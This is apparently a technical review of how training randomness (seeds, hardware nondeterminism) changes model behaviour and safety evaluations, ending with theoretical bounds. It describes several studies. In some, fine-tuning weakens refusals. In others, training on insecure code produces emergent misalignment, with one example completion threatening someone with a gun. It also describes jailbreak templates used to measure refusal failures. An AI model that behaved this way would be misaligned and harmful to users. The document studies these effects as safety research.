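The background textures had more of some colours than others, which could have influenced the choice of grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on a black background, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the new agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents' preferences between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line.

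So the apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Testing a single agent, or many agents only on the red line, would have hidden this. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the line. The researchers expected no ambiguity, but these agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, a result that remains unexplained.

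### Rare outliers among 512 agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek next looked for unusual runs. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids and so allows more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair. They searched the results using clustering software, outlier-detection software and simple sorting.

Each agent is named after its seed. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in pure red, green or blue. Agent-9510 lost much of its capability when the maze contained two white lines, although it had learned to reach a white line.

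With 1,000 mazes per test, random variation in the mazes gives preference scores a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, so Agent-439's behaviour is not measurement noise. The frequency of such agents is much less certain, because one case in 512 runs gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. Even that interval assumes that the researchers specified the behaviour before looking. They actually searched 22 measurements per agent for anything strange, and some agent will always be the most unusual in such a search.

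A smaller experiment would probably have missed this outlier. If its true frequency is 1 in 512, there is an 82% chance that 100 runs would include no such agent.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that an explanation of a model's behaviour may hold only for the checkpoint that researchers studied. They caution that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn anything general about shape. Agents trained in more varied environments might show a real preference between colour and shape.

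### Harmless fine-tuning and harmful answers

Ramanauskas and Şimşek considered such experiments infeasible on frontier models, but researchers can repeat the fine-tuning of smaller language models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied the known problem that fine-tuning a safe model on ordinary, harmless instructions can weaken its refusals. They used two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, and versions of two public instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, without safety-related questions. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset five times, using a different seed each time.

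The researchers saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data and tested each one on 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the model fulfils, as judged by another language model. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially for both models and both sets of instructions, but the increase varied with the seed. The spread was widest for Llama after four passes through Dolly, where the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests.

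This range probably overstates the effect of training randomness, partly because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, which adds variation. With 440 requests, sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 2 points, and five such scores would typically span 4 to 5 points. The range is also the most extreme of many comparisons. Fraser and colleagues also ran the tests at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely piece of text, so any remaining difference comes from training.

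The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges over five seeds overlapped considerably. A researcher who used only one seed might have found no effect or the opposite effect.

In the same study, repeated runs support another difference more clearly. The researchers replaced the answers in both instruction sets with ones Llama had written, then fine-tuned it again, five times on each set. These models were much less harmful than those trained on the human-written answers. This suggests that the new content in human-written answers weakens refusals more than the mechanics of fine-tuning do.

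### A seed effect larger than every intervention

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Ayoub Kirouane and Christos Petrocheilos fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly improved, so they built new sets of training data and interpreted the small differences between the results. They measured the seed effect only afterwards, by training one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family with three seeds. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The seed set the initial values of some of those matrices and the order of the data.

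| Seed | Mean accuracy | Score on logic questions | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The best and worst runs differed by 7.7 points, more than any measured effect of data or training method. This gap invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. One concerned the choice of training examples. They had selected about 15,600 examples for well-structured reasoning and expected these to beat a random selection by more than 2 points, but the advantage was only 0.5 points.

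Test-set noise is unlikely to explain the gap. If mistakes were independent, scores on 1,000 equally weighted questions at this level of accuracy would have a standard deviation of at most about 1.4 points, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4. Part of the gap may come from how the answers were formatted. The scoring software first looks for a final line in a set format, and 41% of the weakest run's answers lacked that line.

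Other properties hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words. The length is better evidence of stability, because the language score was at its maximum in every run and had little room to vary. A recipe can therefore be reliable for some properties but not others, so each property needs its own claim about what happens in most runs.

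Three runs give little information about how often the low result occurs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe it as an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three, but one failure in three runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true failure rate. Their 95% interval for the standard deviation is also wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

They also calculated how many runs of each recipe a fair comparison would need. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number is

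n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4/Δ)².

By this calculation, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per recipe and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40, which was more than the study could run. One effect on accuracy did hold up. Adding a second phase of training changed accuracy by 6.9 points, as estimated from 15 separately trained models.

### Emergent misalignment on one seed but not the other

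Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested how reliably it appears in 12 open models. Each model was fine-tuned on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, using two seeds. The resulting models completed 240 neutral sentences three times each, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. For the sentence beginning "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

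Two models were significantly less aligned on both seeds after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Three were significantly less aligned on only one seed, and the rest on neither. The table gives the difference in score between the secure and insecure versions of each affected model, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
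|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Alignment was lower on both seeds for all five models. If one result is significant and another isn't, that doesn't prove the two differ. Two runs per model are too few to tell whether some runs acquire the broad misbehaviour and others don't, or whether runs vary along a continuous range.

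Seed 200 gave the larger effect in all five models. If the runs were independent, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five 1 time in 16, so this may be coincidence. It may also have happened because runs with the same seed had something in common, such as the order of the data.

The seed also affects when misalignment appears during training. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend early stopping because their models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who reused step 24 from the first run would have obtained a misaligned model from the second. Stopping at step 12 avoided this, but the model had learned only 75% of the coding task by then. Early stopping therefore requires testing the checkpoints from each new run,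 and it helps only against misbehaviour that the tests can detect.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer a partial counterpoint. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice and looked for runs that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned. They varied how the learning rate changed during training and did not study the seed. The largest advantage they found shrank as they evaluated the models on more samples, as it would if it came from test noise. Their result covers one model and one dataset, so it doesn't rule out real differences between seeds elsewhere, but it shows that a small evaluation can create apparent differences.

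### Benchmarks with one run per condition

Research on emergent misalignment often relies on very few runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds and reports the mean, which can hide a bad run.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduce EMERGE, a benchmark for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned 8 open models on 13 datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations, because repeating them all would have needed much more computing. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test items and, as they acknowledge, leave out variation between training runs, so the total uncertainty is larger.

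This matters most for models with similar scores. An EMERGE score of 0 means fine-tuning did not change the model's alignment, and 1 is the worst possible result. Averaged over the datasets, Ministral-3-14B scores 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B scores 0.001. Variation between seeds is unlikely to reverse that gap. But the benchmark also treats Qwen3-8B, at 0.236, as clearly more susceptible than Gemma-3-12B, at 0.220.

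Suppose each score varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging over 13 independent runs would reduce this to about 0.014 per model, and the difference between two models would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. That is larger than the gap of 0.016, so the ranking could easily change on retraining. The true standard deviation is unknown because EMERGE contains no repeated runs from which to estimate it.

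For 12 of the 13 datasets, EMERGE includes a control model trained with the same seed on the same prompts, but with harmless answers. Domingues and colleagues argue that training randomness therefore cannot cause a difference between a model and its control. A shared seed removes some sources of difference, such as the order of the data, but the effect of the harmful answers may still depend on which seed the two models share. Schreiber and Goldstein also compared each model with a control separately for each seed, and for Llama-3.1-70B the measured difference was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other.

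## Experiments that repeat the pretraining of language models

The fine-tuning experiments reused a small number of pretrained checkpoints, so they can't show how much chance matters in pretraining. Measuring that requires repeating pretraining, the stage of training that takes the most compute. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models with 7 billion parameters (weights) each. Each run used 256 Nvidia A100 chips for about 60 hours, or about 15,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 299 runs without a failure needed to bound the share of failing runs at 1% would take about 4.6 million chip-hours.

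Post-training takes much less computation than pretraining. For a model with 1 billion parameters, Chang and colleagues used about 745 hours on newer H200 chips to repeat pretraining, and about 30 hours to post-train the result. A researcher can therefore repeat post-training about 25 times in the chip time needed for one new pretraining run.

Most of the evidence comes from a few large sets of repeated runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to an existing family of English-language models, giving ten runs at each of five sizes. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, with three seeds for each combination, using about 820,000 hours on H100 chips. The last column of the table gives the zero-failure bound on the share of failing runs for these sets and for the 25 BERT models of Sellam and colleagues.

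| Source of the runs | Model size | Runs per recipe | What changes between runs | 95% upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellam and colleagues | BERT | 25 | Initial weights and data order | 11.3% |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14 to 410 million | 10 | Initial weights and data order | 26% |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Initial weights only | 26% |
| Magnusson and colleagues | Up to 1 billion | 3 | Initial weights and data order | 63% |

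These sets are therefore much better at showing how ordinary runs differ than at ruling out rare bad ones.

### Whether two runs fail on the same prompts

Chang and colleagues asked whether a second pretraining run, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model that fails on the same prompts. They used jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

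The researchers started from DataDecide's 1-billion-parameter models, three for each of 25 datasets. The training recipes differed only in their pretraining data, so each dataset corresponds to one recipe. The researchers post-trained each of the 75 models twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times, for a total of about 9.6 million answers. WildGuard, an automated judge, labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The result for each model is a list of non-refusal rates, one per prompt.

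If two models fail on the same prompts, their lists rise and fall together and the correlation between them is close to 1. But 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would have a measured correlation below 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this noise as follows:

1. Split each model's answers to every prompt into the odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, and calculate the correlation h between the two resulting lists.
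2. Convert h into the reliability of the full list of 20 answers, ρ = 2h/(1 + h).
3. Divide the measured correlation between models a and b by √(ρₐ × ρ_b).

The division works because sampling noise increases the variance of each list but does not, on average, change the covariance between them. For example, if h is 0.90 for both models, ρ is 0.947, and a measured correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.81.

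| What the two models have in common | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation between two models' failures by 0.173, and using new data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. On all 25 datasets, the correlation was highest for models from the same pretraining run, lower for models from different runs on the same data, and lowest for models from different runs on different data. The square of the correlation gives the share of variation in one model's failures that the other model's failures can account for. This share is about 97% for two models from the same pretraining run, but only about 66% for two models from different runs on the same data.

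Some prompts are hard for every model to resist, which raises all three correlations. A subset of 1,212 prompts combined 300 requests with 91 templates, so Chang and colleagues could estimate the general effect of each request and each template and subtract both. On this subset, subtracting these effects increased the drop in correlation caused by a new pretraining run from 0.210 to 0.525. The models differed most in how they responded to particular combinations of request and template.

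Most of a model's known weaknesses remain after retraining. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts on which one model failed most often and tested other models on them. A second model from the same pretraining run failed 99.4% as often as the first, and a model from a new run on the same data failed 93.1% as often.

That difference of about 7% can still mislead a developer. If the developer retrains a model and tests it on the prompts that worked best against the old checkpoint, the failure rate will tend to fall even if the new model is no safer overall, because testers chose those prompts to suit the old model. A fresh sample of prompts from the stated distribution avoids this bias.

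The ranking of weaknesses also changes between seeds. The most successful of the 91 templates on one model remained the most successful in 67% of pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining seed. A developer who uses one checkpoint to decide which weakness to fix first may therefore choose the wrong weakness for the next checkpoint.

A model's pattern of failures is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. For each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues took the model from one post-training seed and compared its list of failures with those of the 75 models from the other seed. The most similar list came from the same pretraining run every time. They identified the pretraining data of a held-out run in only 24 of 50 attempts.

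### How often a model fails

The failure rate r(T(s)) depends only on how often a model fails, and two models can refuse equally often but fail on different prompts. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed each model's average non-refusal rate separately and divided its variance among three sources.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12% to 70% |
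| Pretraining run, with the same data | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The choice of data hardly affects which prompts a model fails on. It may have the largest effect on how often the model fails, but the intervals overlap so much that the pretraining run could have a larger one.

Developers often compare datasets by training one model on each. Chang and colleagues tested how reliable this is for safety by taking one model trained on each of two datasets and checking which refused more often. In 23.4% of comparisons, the result contradicted the ranking based on the averages of all six models per dataset. The true error rate is probably higher, because those averages include the models being compared and are only estimates.

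The size of the error is unsurprising because the noise in a single model's result is about as large as the differences between datasets that a developer wants to detect. A single model's result estimates its dataset's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, and the averages for the 25 datasets have a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

With three pretraining runs per dataset, each post-trained once, the standard error falls to 1.99 points. Repeating only post-training would help less. If the variance shares are taken at face value, pretraining accounts for 32 of the 51 percentage points of variance that remain once the data are fixed. Even with unlimited post-training seeds on one pretrained model, the standard error would therefore still be about 2.7 points.

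Magnusson and colleagues had earlier used a similar test for general abilities. They ranked datasets by the scores of models with 150 million parameters and checked the ranking against the average scores of three runs at 1 billion parameters. The small models' ranking was correct for about 80% of dataset pairs. A single full-size model therefore put two datasets in the wrong order for refusals about as often as a much smaller model did for general abilities.

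### How far the jailbreak results extend

All the models in this experiment have at most 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems in use have. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on one dataset at two smaller sizes, with four post-training seeds.

| Parameters | Same pretraining run | New pretraining run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 |
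| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 |

The difference is smallest at the largest size, but it doesn't shrink steadily as size increases. Three sizes on one dataset are too few to predict the difference for models a hundred times larger.

The models also belong to one family, with the same architecture and nearly the same post-training. On one dataset, replacing the safety data barely changed the effect of a new pretraining run, which lowered the correlation by 0.178 instead of 0.175. Post-training ended before the reinforcement-learning stages in the original recipe, and those stages might increase or reduce the similarity between runs.

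The post-training seeds changed only the order of the examples, so the correlation of 0.984 is not evidence that post-training in general has little effect on which prompts a model fails on. An earlier study of BERT that Chang and colleagues cite found, by contrast, that a new fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement between models on ordinary language tasks than a new pretraining seed did.

Another weakness is that the automated judge often missed refusals. Its labels implied that models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time on average, but checking a sample lowered the estimate to 27.8%. If the judge makes the same mistake on nearly identical answers from two models, it also makes those models look more alike than they are. To test for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. Models from the same pretraining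 run still agreed more closely than models from different runs. The difference in correlation was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels for the same answers. The 95% interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so there is good evidence that the difference exists but only weak evidence about its size.

### Why fixing the seed does not reproduce a model

Chang and colleagues tested whether repeating a pretraining run from the same seed gives a model with the same weaknesses, as it would if the seed determined the trained model. They repeated the run for one of DataDecide's 1-billion-parameter models twice, using the same code and data, and confirmed that the initial weights were bit-for-bit identical. They then post-trained each pretrained model with four seeds and compared the results.

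| What the two models have in common | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining seed, but different runs | 0.844 |
| The same recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.814 |

Using the same seed reduced the distance between a new run and the original by less than a fifth. The researchers also trained one model that shared only the original's initial weights and another that shared only its data order. Sharing either one alone did not make the models measurably more alike.

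In a separate test, three runs from the same seed diverged quickly. After the first training step, between 93 and 96 of the model's 99 blocks of weights already differed, by a few parts in a million overall. By step 100, the difference had grown to about 2%. The logged training error, printed to four digits, first differed somewhere between step 7 and step 26. The final weights of one full rerun were 94% as far from the original run's weights as those of a run with a different seed.

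The runs probably diverged because a GPU splits a long sum into pieces and adds them in whatever order they finish, and each order gives a slightly different rounding error. Chang and colleagues suspect one such sum in the part of the network that relates words to each other, but did not isolate it. Runs on the same machine diverged about as fast as runs on different machines, so the divergence did not require different hardware.

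Kwok and colleagues had shown that training can amplify such tiny differences even when nothing else is random. To decide whether two copies of a network had reached different solutions, they blended the weights of the two in varying proportions. If some blend makes much larger errors than either copy does, a barrier separates the copies. In symbols, with weights θ and θ′, loss ℓ (the measure of error) and blending proportion a between 0 and 1, the barrier is the largest value of

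ℓ(aθ + (1 − a)θ′) − aℓ(θ) − (1 − a)ℓ(θ′).

A barrier can appear even between two networks that compute the same thing, because their internal units may be in a different order and blending the networks would then mix unrelated units. Kwok and colleagues rearranged the units of one copy to match the other as well as they could, and the barrier did not shrink. They conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, although a better way of matching might still change the result.

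In a small image classifier, the effect of a disturbance had dropped considerably after 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, a disturbance had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, 0.5% of training is about 350 steps. Nobody has shown that this figure carries over to language models, but if it does, rounding errors enter well within the sensitive period.

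Kwok and colleagues also found that training was more stable when the network was wider and had fewer layers, or when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start. Combining these changes reduced the early sensitivity but did not remove it. Longer pretraining did not always make later fine-tuning more stable. On two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers, and a larger language model fine-tuned on mathematics problems showed a similar pattern.

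Given these findings, the distribution over runs depends on hardware noise as well as the seed. A developer who retrains a tested model from the same seed gets a new model, which needs its own tests. Testing one model from every possible seed would not be enough to verify a claim about all runs, because each seed can lead to many models.

Deterministic software would let a developer or an auditor reproduce one checkpoint exactly. This would help verify where a model came from, but it wouldn't improve other runs of the recipe.

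Disturbances late in training have much smaller effects than early ones, so copies of one mostly trained model, each finished with different random choices, would probably resemble each other far more than independent runs do. Producing such copies takes less compute than training every model from scratch, but counting them as independent runs would make the training recipe look more reliable than it is.

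### Scores are more stable than individual answers

Average scores on ordinary tests change little between pretraining runs. The table shows four tests from Madaan and colleagues, whose ten models differed only in their initial weights. The last column gives the usual 95% margin of error for one model, which reflects only the limited number of questions.

| Test | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs | Margin for one model |
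|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a described scene) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | ± 0.93 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | ± 2.74 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | ± 3.98 |
| COPA (choosing the more plausible alternative) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | ± 8.30 |

The spread is widest on the two shortest tests, as would be expected if much of it came from test noise, which Jordan found in image classifiers. Scores and their spread also depend on the format of the test. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models averaged 25.9%, close to guessing, when they had to choose a letter, and scores varied between runs by 0.57 points. When the researchers instead compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer, the mean rose to 37.5% and the variation fell to 0.22 points.

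Ordinary scores can vary more with other training recipes. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some training datasets, scores on most tests had standard deviations of up to 2 points across their 1-billion-parameter runs.

Individual answers are much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of models from different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, two models with this kappa choose the same answer about 62% of the time, although their overall scores are nearly equal.

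Measures of social bias also varied widely between these runs. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small or poorly designed tests rather than to real differences between the models. Sellam and colleagues had found large differences in gender bias between BERT runs, but their test was also small, with only 60 occupations. This evidence doesn't show that bias is stable across runs, though its true variation may be smaller than the scores suggest.

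Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked below the level of answers, at the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They treated the models from different seeds as draws from one distribution and measured how far apart two models' predictions p and p′ were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

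KL(p, p′) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/p′(w)), summing over all possible next tokens w.

The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and one model gives them 90% and 10% while the other gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

Using five runs at each size from PolyPythias, Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases in training:

- Until about step 16, all models make nearly uniform predictions and hardly change.
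- Until about step 256, they quickly become more alike, because all of them learn how common each word is.
- Until about step 2,000, they quickly become less alike as they learn to use the preceding text.
- From then on, they slowly become more alike again.

The third phase shows why similar training progress is weak evidence of similar behaviour. In that phase, every model gets better at predicting the text, yet their predictions become less alike. The models would have to agree only if they all predicted the text perfectly, and until then they can make different errors.

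In the last phase of training, runs of the same size became more alike faster when the models were larger. Runs of the smallest model ended training about as far apart as they had started. This suggests that variation between runs may shrink as models grow, but the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and the comparison used 4,662 tokens of English text. Van der Wal and colleagues had also identified one of the five 410-million-parameter runs as unstable, so the average may understate how similar the normal runs are.

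By the end of training, the models gave similar predictions for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of", but differed much more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they were further apart than before training began. An average over all text gives most weight to the common cases, where runs agree, so a developer worried about rare situations can't rely on overall similarity between runs.

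### Two unstable runs out of fifty

van der Wal and colleagues also looked for runs that had gone wrong. They compared the final scores of the ten runs at each size on four tests and marked any run more than two standard deviations from the mean. Only two of the fifty stood out, both at 410 million parameters. These were also the only runs in which the training error had suddenly jumped, which makes a coincidence of test scores an unlikely explanation.

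Both unstable runs had the largest model size, but this is weak evidence that larger models fail more often. If two unstable runs were distributed at random among the fifty, both would have the same model size about 18% of the time. For the 410-million-parameter recipe alone, two unstable runs in ten give a 95% upper bound of 51% on the share of runs that are unstable.

The researchers then tested whether instability could be detected early from the weights. They described each checkpoint by summary statistics, such as the average size and spread of its weights, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two unstable runs left the third state too early and later returned to earlier states. Their paths became unusual long before their test scores dropped.

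A summary of each full path accounted for 99% of the variation in final scores among the ten runs of that size. The researchers fitted and evaluated this relationship on the same ten runs, so it may work less well on new ones. When they used only the first part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%) for a reliable prediction.

Developers can see that these two runs failed, because the training error jumped and ordinary scores fell. Retraining could change which harmful requests a model answers without producing either sign. Chang and colleagues found such changes between pretraining runs on all 25 of their datasets, so retraining normally produces them, even when the runs are stable.

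## Theorems about typical trained networks

Repeating pretraining hundreds of times is too expensive, so a theorem that covers runs nobody has carried out would be very useful. Some theorems bound the average failure rate of trained networks, or the share of bad networks. How useful these theorems are depends on what they treat as random and what they assume.

The experiments described so far fixed the training data and varied the seed. The theorems also treat the training examples as independent random draws from a distribution, and much of the probability in them is over that draw. In this section, the error probability α therefore includes the chance that the developer's one training set is unrepresentative.

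### PAC-Bayes bounds on an average

PAC-Bayes theorems (PAC means "probably approximately correct") apply to training methods that output a probability distribution Q over weights. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) calls such models *probabilistic neural networks*. In the version that *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* (2018) describes, the classifier draws a fresh model from Q for every prediction.

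The theorem bounds r(Q), the failure rate on new inputs averaged over models drawn from Q. The bound depends on three quantities:

- r̂(Q), the average error of the same models on the training data
- N, the number of training examples
- KL(Q, Q₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and a reference distribution Q₀ that the developer fixes before seeing the data

Fehlauer and colleagues applied this divergence to predictions. Here it is the average of ln(Q(w)/Q₀(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, in units called nats, and it measures how far the data have moved the distribution. In a common form of the theorem, with probability at least 1 − α over the training set,

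r(Q) ≤ r̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q, Q₀) + ln(2√N/α)) / (2N)].

Networks drawn from Q₀ are independent of the training data, so their training error is an unbiased estimate of their true error. The KL term is needed because this estimate becomes less reliable as Q gives more weight to networks selected using the training data.

Suppose Q₀ and Q are bell curves of the same width, and training moves the centre of each of a million weights by a tenth of a standard deviation. The KL is then 1,000,000 × 0.1²/2, or 5,000 nats. With 50,000 training examples and α at 5%, the logarithm adds only 9 nats and the square root is 0.224, so the average failure rate exceeds the average training error by at most about 22 percentage points.

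A tighter form of the bound helps when the training error is small. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) explains that the square root loses most in that case. The tighter form takes the largest failure rate p for which

r̂ ln(r̂/p) + (1 − r̂) ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q, Q₀) + ln(2√N/α)) / N.

If the training error is zero, the left side is −ln(1 − p), and in the example p is at most 9.5%.

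For neural networks, PAC-Bayes bounds on the error rate have often been above 100%, which makes them useless. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives the example of a 100-unit network that fits its training data perfectly, for which the bound is uninformative even with a million examples. According to the same paper, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first informative bounds for practical networks in 2017, though these were still loose.

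Q determines which networks the average covers. If Q is a bell curve around the weights of one trained network, the average covers noisy copies of that network. To support an average claim about the recipe, Q would have to be the distribution of T(s) over all seeds, and nobody has a usable formula for that distribution in an ordinary large network. The bound holds for every Q at once, so a developer can apply it to whatever Q a run produces. Each run still needs its own calculation, because a run that adapts too closely to the data can have a KL large enough to make the bound useless.

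### Bounds for a single drawn model

Developers normally train a model from one random seed and keep it. An average failure rate of 9.5% across seeds gives them little assurance about that model, because by Markov's inequality up to 48% of seeds could produce models that fail on more than 20% of inputs.

*Disintegrated* PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the single model drawn. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) develops a general method for deriving them. One simple version takes the tighter inequality above and replaces the average training error with the drawn model's own, and the KL with ln(Q(w)/Q₀(w)) at the drawn weights. In the example, this logarithm has a mean of 5,000 nats and a standard deviation of 100, so it varies little between draws.

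The bound now holds with probability at least 1 − α over the training set and the draw from Q together. By Markov's inequality, this implies a most-runs claim, with draws from Q in place of runs. If α is 1 in 10,000, then for at least 99% of training sets, at most 1% of draws violate their bound.

Lowering α makes bad draws rarer and barely raises the limit on the failure rate, because α enters the limit only through a logarithm. For a drawn model with no training errors and a log ratio of 5,000 nats, the limit is about 9.5% when α is 1 in 10,000. When α is 1 in a trillion, the limit rises only to 9.6%, and for nearly every training set at most one draw in a million violates its bound. The theorem can thus guarantee that the share δ of bad models is extremely small, but its limit ε on the failure rate of the others remains very high.

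### Random networks that fit the data

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) analyse a training method called Guess & Check. It redraws all the weights at random until it finds an interpolator, a network that classifies every training example correctly. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that most interpolators found this way also do well on new data, provided that a small network, the teacher, could produce all the correct labels.

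The training data and the guessed weights are random here, and the theorem bounds the share of interpolators with a high error rate. Let p̃ be the probability that a random network agrees with the teacher on every input that the data distribution can produce. The argument has three steps:

1. Guess & Check finds a network equivalent to the teacher after about 1/p̃ guesses on average. Such a network fits any training set, so the method in effect chooses among about 1/p̃ networks.
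2. A network that errs on more than a share ε of inputs fits all N training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN).
3. The chance that any bad network among the 1/p̃ fits the data is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p̃. This is tiny once εN is well above −ln p̃.

The exact result is that if

N > (−ln p̃ + 6 ln(2/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, fewer than a share δ of the interpolators have an error rate of ε or more. A standard PAC-Bayes bound needs about as much data but covers only the average interpolator.

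Large networks have millions of weights, so p̃ might seem hopelessly small. Buzaglo and colleagues show that many settings of a wide network compute the same function as a narrow teacher. They give each unit a scale factor. If the scale factor and one other number are zero, the unit is switched off and its remaining weights can take any value. A random network therefore matches the teacher if it copies the teacher's few units and switches off all the others. For weights with a fixed set of K possible values,

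−ln p̃ ≤ ln K × Σ (d*ₗ d*ₗ₋₁ + 2dₗ), summing over layers l,

where dₗ is the number of units in layer l of the wide network and d*ₗ is the number in the teacher.

For example, a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, one output and four possible values for each weight has about 1.1 million adjustable numbers. If a teacher with 10 units in each hidden layer exists, −ln p̃ is at most 7,087 nats. About 71,000 training examples then ensure, with 99% probability, that fewer than 1% of interpolators err on 10% of inputs or more. As with the disintegrated bounds, reducing the share of bad networks takes far fewer extra examples than lowering the error limit that defines them. Reducing the share to one in a million takes only about 550 more examples, whereas lowering the error limit from 10% to 0.01% takes 71 million in total.

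The weak point is the assumption that a small teacher exists, because nobody knows how small a network could produce all the correct labels for a real task. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test error of two standard image classifiers on ImageNet. For ResNet18, with an error of about 30%, the teacher could have about 241,000 parameters and an eighth of the channels in each layer. For ResNet50, with an error of about 25%, it could have about 159,000 parameters. They note that failing to train such a teacher would not show that none exists, because ordinary training might not find it.

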